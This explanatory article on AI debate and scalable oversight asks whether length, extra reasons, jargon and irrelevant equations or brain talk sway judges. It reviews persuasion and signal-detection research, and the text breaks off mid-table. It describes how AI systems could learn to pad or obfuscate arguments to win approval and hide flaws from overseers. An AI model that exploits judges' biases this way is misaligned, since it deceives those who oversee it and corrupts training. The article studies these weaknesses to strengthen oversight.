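# Whether argument length and apparent rigor mislead judges in AI debate and oversight

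## What it means for an argument's form to mislead a judge

AI oversight means checking what artificial intelligence (AI) systems say and do, and correcting them when they go wrong. In much of this work, a judge, who may be a person or another AI system, reads one or more answers and the arguments for them, then decides which answer is right. A language model in this role is called an AI judge. Developers use large numbers of these decisions to train later versions of a system, so a weakness in the judge can shape what the system learns to write.

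An argument may win because it is long, lists many reasons or sounds technical, even when none of this makes its conclusion better supported. How much harm this does is an empirical question, and the evidence is easy to misread because "misleading a judge" can mean several different things. A feature of an argument can sway a judge without making that judge much less accurate. Separately, judges can fail because some arguments are too long for anyone to check.

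### Ratings, consultancy and debate

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether rice left in the pot overnight is safe to eat after reheating. The right answer is no, because spores of a common bacterium can survive the first boiling, and the bacteria that grow from them overnight can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. A plausible wrong answer is "yes, because reheating kills the bacteria".

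The most common way to put human judgement into training is to show people both answers and ask which is better. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts human preferences as scores, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can fail when the rater has never heard of the toxin. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training produces models that merely sound truthful. Research on scalable oversight tries to avoid this problem by finding ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check.

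In debate, one of these methods, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. When the first system says that reheating rice kills the bacteria, the second can reply that the toxin remains, which gives a judge who knew nothing about the subject the fact that decides the question.

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and nobody replies. Michael and colleagues had their consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time, and they intended the setup as a worst-case version of RLHF, with an adviser who sometimes tries to deceive. They also doubled the consultant's text limit so that the judge could receive as much argument per round as in a debate. People played all the roles, and the questions were about stories the judges had not read. Judges were right in 84% of debates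 and 74% of consultancies.

### Why truth should have the advantage

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Neither agent has to lie, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one, though later experimenters have usually assigned the sides. The proposal depends on the paper's explicit claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that trains by playing against a copy of itself should find that honesty wins.

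They illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only one line of attack and defence, not a full list of considerations for and against each place. Irving and colleagues argue that if both players are strong, the outcome of that line is evidence about how all the others would have gone.

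Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments are usually long because they contain many smaller arguments, and that a debate can be short because it follows only one branch. Their example is a count of prime numbers. One debater, Alice, claims a total for some large range and a total for each half of it. If the overall total is wrong and the parts add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. For a range of a million numbers, about twenty halvings lead to a single number, and the judge only has to check some sums and test whether that number is prime. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick checks (polynomial time) can verify only problems in the class NP when a single adviser supplies the evidence, but with two ideal debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be far larger.

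A second part of the design reduces the advantage of making many arguments. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are. Human competitive debate, by contrast, penalises speakers who leave points unanswered. Irving and colleagues recognised that judges might not follow their rule. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

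The 2018 paper offers little evidence on how judges handle rhetoric. In its main experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing pixels to an image classifier. Six pixels chosen this way raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the experiment could not test the effect of padding or jargon because the programs could only reveal pixels. On human judges, the paper mostly raises concerns. People might be unable to follow a debate of a hundred statements even if each step was easy to check. They might also show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives an example using two arguments with the same invalid logical form. From "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive", people frequently accept the conclusion that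 some addictive things are not cigarettes. When "cigarettes" and "addictive things" are swapped throughout, they usually reject the resulting conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned these worries into a research programme. They describe debate as an amplifier, because debaters learn whatever wins and so help a judge who can follow corrections but give more bad reasoning to a judge who likes it. This suggests that debate works only when the judge is above some threshold of ability, though Irving and Askell call this only an intuition and do not claim to know whether people are above it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies the same uncertainty with a formal model, and one of its cases is a judge who can take in only limited information.

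The uncertainty remains. In its 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still puts debate near the centre of its plans and calls systematic human error a major problem for debate. The team lists obfuscated arguments as a separate problem. These are long arguments containing a false step that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists open questions about human raters. It assumes that an output's quality is knowable in principle, that the model knows more about the task than its raters do, and that the raters' preferences are used in training. It asks whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to confident raters, pooled several people's ratings, or let raters talk before they decide. It also asks whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth collecting fewer ratings, and what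 raters should ask the model if they can question it. Weaker AI assistants might help, but raters may ignore them or follow them uncritically. Another question, basic to debate, is whether people can tell which of two copies of a model is correct when one points out flaws in the other's argument. The last question treats surface features as a possible help to judges. The agenda notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or crispness without being experts themselves, and asks whether AI systems give off similar signals.

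### Soundness, surface features and three ways to inflate an argument

Here, an argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. A surface feature is any property of an argument that can change without affecting whether the argument is sound, such as length or vocabulary. Apparent rigor is the impression of careful reasoning that equations, technical terms or formal structure give, whether or not the reasoning is careful.

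The wrong answer about rice can grow in three different ways:

| Version | The argument | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes. Reheating kills the bacteria in the rice. | – |
| More reasons | Yes. Reheating kills the bacteria in the rice. The pot had its lid on. The rice was fresh yesterday. It still smells fine. | Number |
| More words | Yes. Once the rice is back on the stove and has heated through from top to bottom, whatever bacteria were living in it will die from the heat. | Length |
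| Technical | Yes. Thermal treatment inactivates the microbial population of the cereal matrix. | Technical flavour |

All four versions fail because none of them deals with the toxin. But a judge might respond to them differently, and for different reasons, so experiments need to vary one thing at a time. This is hard because extra reasons nearly always bring extra words. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, define verbosity bias as a tendency to favour longer responses, yet the verbose speeches in their debates also contain an additional supporting reason, so either the length or the reason could explain an effect. Their definition of pro-jargon bias is cleaner because it covers only specialised or professional-sounding language that makes a speaker seem more credible without adding information or reasoning.

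A second reason strengthens a case if it is true, relevant and independent of the first, and a judge who responds to it is judging well. The number of reasons is a surface feature only when the added ones do not support the conclusion, as with the lid and the smell.

The length heuristic is the rule of thumb that a longer message, or one with more arguments, is a stronger one. It often works in ordinary life, because people who know a subject tend to have more to say about it than people who are bluffing. If 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones are long, and right and wrong answers are equally common, then a long answer has a 60% chance of being right. The rule works only while right answers are more likely than wrong ones to be long. An AI system that can easily write another three paragraphs for either side of any question can remove that difference, so that length is no longer evidence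 of which answer is right. A judge who keeps following the rule will still change verdicts because of length.

### Swaying a judge and making a judge less accurate

The simplest measure of a surface feature's influence is the shift, the percentage-point change in how often judges choose a side once that side has the feature. A shift shows that the feature affects verdicts, but not how many more of them are wrong.

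Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, supplies the missing distinction. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a standard guide to it. Applied to a judge of answers, it needs two figures. The hit rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

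d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first quantity, discriminability, measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones; at zero, the judge cannot tell them apart. The second, the criterion (c), measures how readily the judge accepts any answer, right or wrong, and is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one.

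Suppose a judge reads 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones in plain form and accepts 84 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. When every answer is padded, the judge accepts 93 of the right ones and 31 of the wrong ones. The second pair of rates, and the d′ and c that go with them, come from Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example. For contrast, the last row of the table shows padding that hides the flaws.

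| Answers | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | d′ | c | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Padded, judge more lenient | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 81% |
| Padded, flaws harder to see | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |

In the second row the judge accepts more right answers and more wrong ones, and tells them apart exactly as well as before. Accuracy still drops a little, because a neutral judge has become too lenient. Had the judge begun too strict, accepting 69 of the right answers and 7 of the wrong ones, the same shift would have raised accuracy from 81% to 84%. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found this pattern in language models that had to decide whether an action was warranted. When they moved a model's criterion and kept its discriminability about the same, accuracy rose if the model had started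 out too reluctant to act and fell if it had started out too ready. A single accuracy figure can also hide large differences in behavior. On a test of when to call a software tool, two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples.

The same arithmetic applies to a debate if we count a verdict for the first speaker as an acceptance. Suppose that the first speaker is right half of the time and that only the first speaker pads. With the rates in the first two rows, padding raises that speaker's share of verdicts by 12 points, from 50% to 62%, but lowers the judge's accuracy by only 3 points.

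A cruder measure subtracts the share of wrong answers accepted from the share of right answers accepted. In the example, this difference falls from 68 points to 62 after padding, which wrongly suggests that the judge discriminates less well, even though d′ is unchanged. Research on belief bias had the same problem. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2010 analysis by Dube and colleagues, which suggested that apparent differences in people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones might be an artifact of the wrong measurement model.

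Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the judge's impressions of right and wrong answers both follow normal curves with the same spread. Researchers can test these assumptions with graded ratings, but not with simple accept-or-reject verdicts.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for thinking that form undermines AI oversight runs as follows.

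1. Surface features raise acceptance when soundness is unchanged. More judges say yes to the padded or technical argument about rice than to the plain one.
2. Judges in AI oversight work under the conditions in which this effect is strongest. They often know less than the system they are judging and have little time. Irving and Askell could not rule out a need for millions of short human interactions, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect AI systems to take on many research tasks for which "human judgement is systematically flawed".
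3. An opponent does not undo the effect. Even after hearing about the toxin, judges lean towards the inflated side more than they would have towards the plain one. Liu and colleagues put a version of this to the test with human judges in October 2026.
4. Training on the verdicts rewards the features. A system that gains approval by padding will learn to pad. Bowkis and colleagues make a related point about mistakes: training for approval leaves behind the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.

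Therefore, oversight becomes less accurate.

If both debaters learn to pad equally well, their advantages may cancel, leaving the judge about as accurate as before but with more to read. Accuracy falls only if the features help wrong answers more than right ones, appear more on one side than the other, or make flaws harder to see. In the last case d′ goes down, and adjusting the judge's leniency will not restore it.

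## More arguments and longer arguments

Most experiments on whether quantity persuades come from social psychology, and the best-known are about forty years old. Typically, students read a message in favour of something they opposed, such as a switch from semesters to trimesters. The researchers varied how many reasons the message gave, or how many words it spent on each, and then asked students to rate their opinions on a numbered scale. There is no agreed right answer about trimesters, so these experiments can show that quantity changes readers' opinions, but not how often it leads them to a wrong verdict. They also provide evidence about which readers it sways, which is relevant to the argument's second premise, which assumes that judges in AI oversight are among the easiest to sway.

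### Two routes to persuasion

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of deciding whether to accept a message. A systematic reader checks whether the arguments support the conclusion. A heuristic reader applies a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right" or "I tend to agree with people I like". Chaiken treated the choice as a trade-off between effort and reliability. Rules take less effort, but someone who relies on them too heavily will accept or reject some conclusions that they would have judged differently after a closer reading. This implies that people will read carefully when being right matters to them and use rules when it does not.

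*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) gives a similar account under different names. On the central route, readers relate the arguments to what they already know and judge the case on its merits. On the peripheral route, they respond to something simpler, such as an attractive speaker or the number of reasons. Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and picks the answer that best fits the material. The other hasn't studied and guesses, reasoning that "a" is seldom right, or that "c" has come up twice already so "b" is worth a try. The second student may understand and remember every question, but is relying on knowledge of exams rather than the subject.

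Their example of the number of arguments acting as a cue is an imaginary cigarette advertisement that offers twenty reasons why the brand is best. Smokers over fifty may study the list, and if its health arguments are good, their opinion of the brand may change for a long time. Teenagers who don't smoke may form a temporary good impression just because there seem to be so many arguments.

Which route people take depends on both motivation and ability. Researchers have mostly varied motivation by changing how much the issue matters to the reader, which they call involvement. But a debate judge or a paid rater may be highly motivated and still unable to follow the argument. Petty and Cacioppo expect such readers to think as far as they can and then fall back on shortcuts. If they are right, paying raters more or telling them to be careful will help little on a question about bacterial toxins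 unless the raters can also learn about toxins.

The length heuristic is one of these shortcuts. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) suggests that people learn it when the compelling messages they encounter are usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones.

The two-route account predicts that readers rely more on cues when they weigh the arguments less. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found this pattern with source expertise as the cue. Attitudes depended mainly on the quality of the arguments when an issue was personally relevant, and mainly on whether the source was an expert when it was not.

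### Three arguments or nine

Petty and Cacioppo applied the account to the number of arguments in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Undergraduates with either a lot or very little at stake read an editorial promoting a campus policy. It gave three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) summarises the results as follows.

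| Readers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Uninvolved | Nine persuade more than three | Nine persuade more than three |
| Involved | Nine persuade more than three | Nine persuade less than three |

In signal detection terms, the extra arguments made uninvolved students more willing to agree with good and bad cases alike, much as a more lenient criterion would. For involved students the effect looked more like a gain in discriminability, because nine arguments gave them more chances than three to notice whether a case was good or bad. A long list is therefore not in itself a threat to a judge, since a judge who examines the arguments can find fault with each additional bad one.

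This comparison holds only to the extent that "strong" arguments are sound, and they may not be. Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people who are told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) cites O'Keefe's 1990 point that, under this definition, researchers would not count it as evidence against the theory if "strong" arguments persuaded careful readers no better than "weak" ones. A fallacy that nobody notices also counts as a strong argument. The 1984 pattern therefore shows careful readers turning against nine reasons whose flaws they can see. If a capable AI system offers nine false reasons whose flaws careful judges don't notice, the same pattern predicts that those judges will find them more convincing than three such reasons.

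Chaiken's experiment, four years earlier, had less clear results. Her students read an interview in which a university administrator argued either for trimesters or for sleeping much less than eight hours a night. He gave either two or six reasons, and he either praised or insulted undergraduates, which made him seem likable or unlikable. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, while the others expected to discuss something else. Students who expected to discuss his topic changed their opinions significantly more after six reasons than after two. The others also changed more after six, but the difference was not significant.

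Averaged over the two versions of the speaker, the four extra reasons added about 1.7 points of persuasion on a 15-point scale among the involved students and about 0.8 points among the uninvolved ones. Only one of these gains was statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the two gains differ. When Chaiken tested the difference, she got a p-value of 0.24, which means that if the number of reasons mattered equally to both groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Most of the gain among involved students came from the unlikable speaker, who moved them by 0.48 points with two reasons and 3.28 with six. The likable speaker moved them by 2.20 points with two reasons and 2.79 with six.

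At this stage Chaiken treated the number of arguments as part of a message's content, which careful readers ought to weigh. The idea that readers could use number or length as a rule of thumb came later. Assuming her arguments were reasonably good, her results for involved readers fit the pattern Petty and Cacioppo reported in 1984. Her uninvolved readers showed at most a weak version of the effect that Petty and Cacioppo found.

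Another of her experiments suggests that the number of arguments is not an especially powerful cue. Eighty students read either five arguments for trimesters from an unlikable speaker or one argument from a likable speaker. Among those told that the change was several years away, the single argument moved opinions by 4.68 points and the five arguments by 2.18, so the speaker's likability affected these readers more than the number of arguments did.

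Chaiken also had an experimenter telephone the students from the first study about ten days later, on the pretext of a campus survey. Among uninvolved students who had read the likable speaker, the average change of opinion had shrunk from 2.59 points to 1.65. The involved students' opinions had stayed roughly the same since the first session. Petty and Cacioppo likewise expect persuasion by the peripheral route to fade sooner than persuasion by the central route. This fading is little help in oversight, because judges usually give their verdict as soon as they finish reading.

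A mock-jury experiment, probably one that Calder, Insko and Yandell published in 1974, comes closer to a debate because both sides argue. Participants imagined that they were jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution and one, four or seven from the defence. According to Catapano, the defendant seemed guiltier the more arguments the prosecution gave, and less guilty the more the defence gave. This fits the idea that padding on both sides at least partly cancels out. But the jurors may not have been wrong, because extra arguments should count if they are relevant and independent of one another.

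In 1987, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* again compared nine arguments with three. To get one group involved, the experimenters let its members vote on their own final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant effect on any outcome, nor did the combination of the two. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, and the paper suggests that mentioning a final exam may have made all the students alert, including those who were supposed to be uninvolved.

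That explanation would make the result consistent with the two-route account, because careful readers of middling arguments have little reason to be swayed by how many there are. But the account would also have fit if nine arguments had swayed the uninvolved students. An experiment tests the account only if the researchers can show, independently of the result, how carefully each group was reading.

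Adding reasons can also backfire when none of them is bad. Weaver, Hock and Garcia, in *"Top 10" reasons*, found across four studies that including mildly strong reasons in a "Top 10" list made the whole message less persuasive. Government agencies and a non-profit seem to have assumed the opposite when they wrote such lists to encourage people to stop smoking, vote or get fit. In Catapano's online survey of 249 people, 59% also expected a high number of arguments to persuade more than a low number.

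Readers may judge a case by the average strength of its arguments, while writers assume that each argument adds to the total. Suppose a strong reason is worth 8 and a mild one is worth 4. Using both raises the total from 8 to 12 but lowers the average from 8 to 6. If readers average, a debater with a strong reason would make the case less persuasive by adding mild ones. A debater with only weak arguments has no high average to lower, so averaging gives that side no reason to be brief.

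### The same three arguments in twice as many words

These comparisons confound the number of arguments with their length. Wood and colleagues separated the two by giving every reader three arguments and varying only their length.

The researchers first measured what 120 psychology students knew about preserving the environment. The students had two minutes to list facts and beliefs about it, and two more to list related things they had done. The researchers counted the entries and split the students into three groups of about forty. A week or two later, each student read an interview with a biology graduate student who was "not very strongly in favor of preservation". His arguments averaged about 160 words each in the long version and between 71 and 83 in the short version. The long version was more detailed but gave essentially the same information, and students in a pretest had rated the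 two about equally strong.

The researchers also varied the quality of the arguments. One strong argument held that environmental rules slow economic growth and raise unemployment, and the strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. One weak argument held that future generations would not be around to enjoy the environment because a third world war would have destroyed most life on the planet. The weak arguments relied partly on the opinions of a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company.

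The table shows the students' average opinions after reading, adjusted for their opinions beforehand. The scale runs from 1 (very favourable to preservation) to 15 (very unfavourable), so a higher number means the speaker was more persuasive. The average before reading was 2.18.

| Students' knowledge | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
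| Moderate | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| Much | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Among students with little knowledge, the long version did 1.65 points better when the arguments were weak and 1.33 points better when they were strong. Among the most knowledgeable students, length made almost no difference, while strong arguments did better than weak ones.

The least informed students, like the others, rated the strong messages as much more valid than the weak ones. But the weak messages changed their opinions slightly more than the strong ones did, though the difference was not significant. Wood and colleagues suggest that these students could spot superficial marks of quality, such as statistics and respectable sources, but had less confidence in what they saw. A judge may therefore notice which argument is better and still not base the verdict on it.

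The experiment was small, with only 8 to 14 people behind each figure in the table. Length had a significant effect among the least informed students, but the effect was not significantly larger for them than for the others (p < 0.17). Chaiken's data have the same weakness, and it affects the claim that matters most for oversight, that readers who know less are more swayed by length. The average reader also did not change sides, since even 5.86 is well within the half of the scale that favours preservation. A judge choosing between two answers might therefore have given the same verdict after reading either version.

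Students rated the speaker as more expert when he gave the long version, but they did not rate his message as more valid. It is hard to see how perceived expertise could explain the effect of length on opinions, because the students whose opinions it changed were those with little knowledge, and they gave him nearly the same expertise ratings for long and short messages (10.73 and 10.74 when the arguments were strong, 8.29 and 8.36 when they were weak). The students with the most knowledge did rate him as more expert when his message was long (11.67 against 10.08 for strong arguments, 9.13 against 6.30 for weak ones), but their opinions barely changed. This contrast is only weak evidence, since the groups are small and the difference between them was not significant.

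Length also matters when no one is trying to persuade. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found in 2015 that people find longer explanations more satisfying. AI judges often prefer longer answers too.

### How well the two-route account has held up

The account has better support for the quality of arguments than for their number. In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) combined the results of many experiments and found that when an issue had consequences for readers, strong arguments persuaded them more and weak arguments persuaded them less, though the effect for weak arguments was somewhat less consistent. But later experiments with far larger samples have cast doubt on how much careful thinking changes people's response to argument quality.

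*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton et al., 2016) repeated a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the original, students read strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam at their university, and those high in need for cognition distinguished more sharply between the two. The replication, with 2,365 participants across 20 sites, found no significant difference of this kind (p = 0.72). Participants still rated the strong arguments above the weak ones, but by much less than in 1983. Whether the arguments were strong or weak accounted for 59% of the relevant variation in ratings in the original and about 3% in the replication.

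Many Labs 3 did not vary the number of arguments, so it cannot show whether nine weak arguments persuade better than three. But the 1984 result depends on an effect similar to the one Many Labs 3 tested, because nine weak arguments can backfire with involved readers only if readers who think harder respond more to argument quality.

Petty and Cacioppo objected to parts of the Many Labs 3 replication, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of these objections in 2017. They found the original pattern with their revised procedure but not with the Many Labs 3 procedure. One possible weakness of Many Labs 3 was its shortened questionnaire for need for cognition, which was less reliable than the full one, although Ebersole and colleagues thought this alone was unlikely to hide the effect in so large a sample.

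Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then ran both procedures in nine locations with 1,219 people. The revised procedure reproduced the 1983 pattern, but the effect was about an eighth of the size the original figures imply, and the team could not show that the revised procedure worked better than the old one (p = 0.135). The 1983 study had also recruited only people in the top and bottom thirds on need for cognition, which makes the difference between groups look larger than it would across the whole population. Thoughtful readers are probably better than others at telling good arguments from bad ones, but only slightly. If so, picking judges who enjoy thinking would improve accuracy only modestly.

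Kruglanski and Thompson accepted many of the classic results but rejected the idea of two routes. In *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999), they argued that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people use both by applying if-then rules they already believe. "If an expert says it, it is probably true" has the same form as "if a rule raises costs, firms will hire fewer people". Cues had seemed effortless to use in earlier experiments because they were usually brief, while the arguments were long. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the source long and demanding, it influenced involved readers more than uninvolved ones.

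On their view, the number of reasons is evidence that is easy to read. A careful judge may rely on it deliberately, believing that people who know a subject give more reasons. Any mistake lies in that belief, which becomes unreliable once AI systems can pad the case for either side. Telling this judge that the belief is out of date might help, but telling them to concentrate would not.

Stiff (1985), in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, had already asked why highly involved readers could not attend to both arguments and cues. He combined earlier experiments and found that supporting evidence counted for more as involvement rose, as the two-route account predicts. But source credibility also counted for more as involvement rose, up to a point, and then for less. Stiff did not find that readers' knowledge changed the effect of supporting evidence, which is hard to reconcile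 with Wood and colleagues' results for more informed students.

The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum with the two routes at its ends, and Wood and colleagues say that people can weigh arguments and use rules of thumb at the same time. They still disagree about the middle of the continuum, where most paid raters probably are. If length behaves like credibility in Stiff's data, raters who go from indifferent to moderately attentive could become more responsive to length, and become less responsive only as their attention increases further.

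No one has yet tested the effect of the number of arguments in a replication as large as Many Labs 3. Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments*, a project that began in June 2026, examines the standard advice to give strong arguments to a motivated audience and many arguments, whatever their quality, to an unmotivated one. This advice is based on the 1984 pattern, and according to the project description, the classic study behind it "has hardly been replicated". Jos Hornikx and Hans Hoeken plan to complete two exact replications, two approximate ones, and a meta-analysis of all the replications by June 2029.

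### Looking expert and looking biased

More recent experiments suggest one reason why adding arguments sometimes helps and sometimes does nothing. Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala proposed that a long list of arguments makes its author seem both more expert and more biased. Readers are more willing to believe someone who seems expert but less willing to believe someone who seems biased, so the two effects can offset each other.

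In the first experiment, 369 people imagined coming across an Instagram story that praised a brand of cold-brew coffee for either three reasons or nine. Those who saw nine reasons thought the author more knowledgeable but more one-sided. They rated the coffee slightly higher, but were no more interested in trying it. In the second, 374 people read either one positive restaurant review or ten by the same reviewer. Those who read ten again thought the reviewer more expert and more biased. The number of reviews made no difference to what people thought of the restaurant, or to whether they wanted to try it or hear more from the reviewer.

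In the third experiment, the researchers tested how many reviews by one person it takes to raise suspicion, showing 969 people between one and ten. Two reviews raised both perceived expertise and perceived bias compared with one, but did not improve attitudes. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only once about a restaurant, and on average participants thought about three reviews would be too many. Catapano concludes that suspicion begins when a writer exceeds what is normal for the setting, so the threshold should be higher for an editorial than for a restaurant review.

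An overall effect of zero can therefore hide two real effects that cancel out. If giving nine reasons adds 0.4 points to a rating by making the author look expert and subtracts 0.4 by making the author look biased, the average rating does not change. A researcher who measured only the final rating would conclude that the number of reasons had no influence. The effects would not cancel for an audience that cared about only one of the two impressions.

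But the evidence for this mechanism is indirect. The researchers varied the number of arguments but only measured how expert and biased the author seemed, and they did so after participants had given their opinion of the product. Someone who likes the sound of the coffee may therefore think well of the person recommending it. Something like this happened in Chaiken's first experiment, where students rated the likable administrator as more expert and less biased than the unlikable one, although both drew on the same pool of arguments.

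*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (Bergman, Hussein, Catapano and Tormala, September 2025) reports the same cancelling pattern across multiple experiments. It describes the harmful impression as persuasive intent, meaning that the author seems to be trying to persuade, where Catapano's article called it bias. It also finds that many arguments can clearly help or clearly hurt, depending on whether readers value expertise more or are more put off by attempts to persuade them.

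This difference could matter a good deal in AI debate, where the judge knows from the start that each debater is trying to win. A long list of reasons might therefore make a debater look more expert without making it look more suspect. A rater comparing two answers from a supposedly neutral assistant, however, might think the assistant is trying a little too hard to persuade if it gives ten reasons for a simple claim. But how many reasons seem excessive depends on what people are used to, and raters who read long answers all day may soon stop noticing the excess.

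## Technical language, equations and brain talk

Readers can judge an answer's length more easily than whether an equation or a brain region in it is relevant to the conclusion. Several researchers have tested this by adding irrelevant scientific material. Most of their experiments also compare explanations deliberately written to be good or bad, so, unlike the studies of trimesters, they can show whether readers still recognise the better explanation when the irrelevant material is present.

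### A meaningless equation

For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) used Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to recruit 200 American adults who reported having a master's degree or a doctorate. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science, and suspected that people in fields where few researchers master mathematics are too much in awe of it.

Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about how a foraging people shares food, and the other was about how a criminal record affects someone's chances of finding work. Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a final sentence, taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with the equation TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf. Neither original abstract mentions sequential effects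 or anything else the symbols could stand for.

The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

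The overall gain and the difference between fields were both statistically significant. But the overall gain was modest, since individual gains had a standard deviation of 21 points and many people preferred the abstract without the equation. The medical group had only 16 people, so the margin of error for its gain is about 8.5 points, and the true gain could be zero or as large as the one in the humanities.

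Eriksson did not test an extra sentence in plain English, so some of the gain may come from length. Someone who cannot follow the equation might also reasonably take it as a sign that the researchers built a mathematical model, and give them credit for the extra work. That judgment is wrong for this abstract, but it follows a rule much like the length heuristic. Both rules fail once a language model can supply the extra text or an equation for either side.

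### Brain talk in explanations of behaviour

The best-known experiments on irrelevant science use neuroscience. In 2008, Weisberg, Keil, Goodstein, Rawson and Gray asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was circular, because it attributed the curse to people making more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants read these explanations with an added remark that brain scans linked the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which does not explain why people make the mistake.

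The remark raised ratings of the bad explanations among 81 novices and among 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course. It did not raise those ratings among 48 neuroscience experts, who rated the good explanations lower when the remark was included.

If brain talk helps bad explanations more than good ones, it makes the two harder to tell apart (a loss of discriminability). But the wording used in the 2008 study may have produced this pattern by accident. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) points out that the circular reasoning was easy to spot in the plain version, where a single sentence said that the curse of knowledge happens because people make more mistakes. In the neuroscience version, "because" introduced a claim about the frontal lobes, and the restatement came afterwards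 in a separate sentence.

Fernandez-Duque's team moved the brain remark to the end and left the explanation unchanged. Among 91 students, the remark raised ratings by 0.88 on a seven-point scale, more than the 0.70 by which good explanations outscored circular ones. It raised ratings of both kinds by similar amounts, so it seems to have made the students more lenient rather than less able to tell good explanations from bad ones.

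Another problem with the 2008 materials was that the explanations with neuroscience were always longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated length from neuroscience. They padded the plain explanations with empty psychological wording and shortened the neuroscience ones, giving a long and a short version of each. In their first study, 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers rated explanations of four findings from −3 (very unsatisfying) to 3 (very satisfying).

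| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
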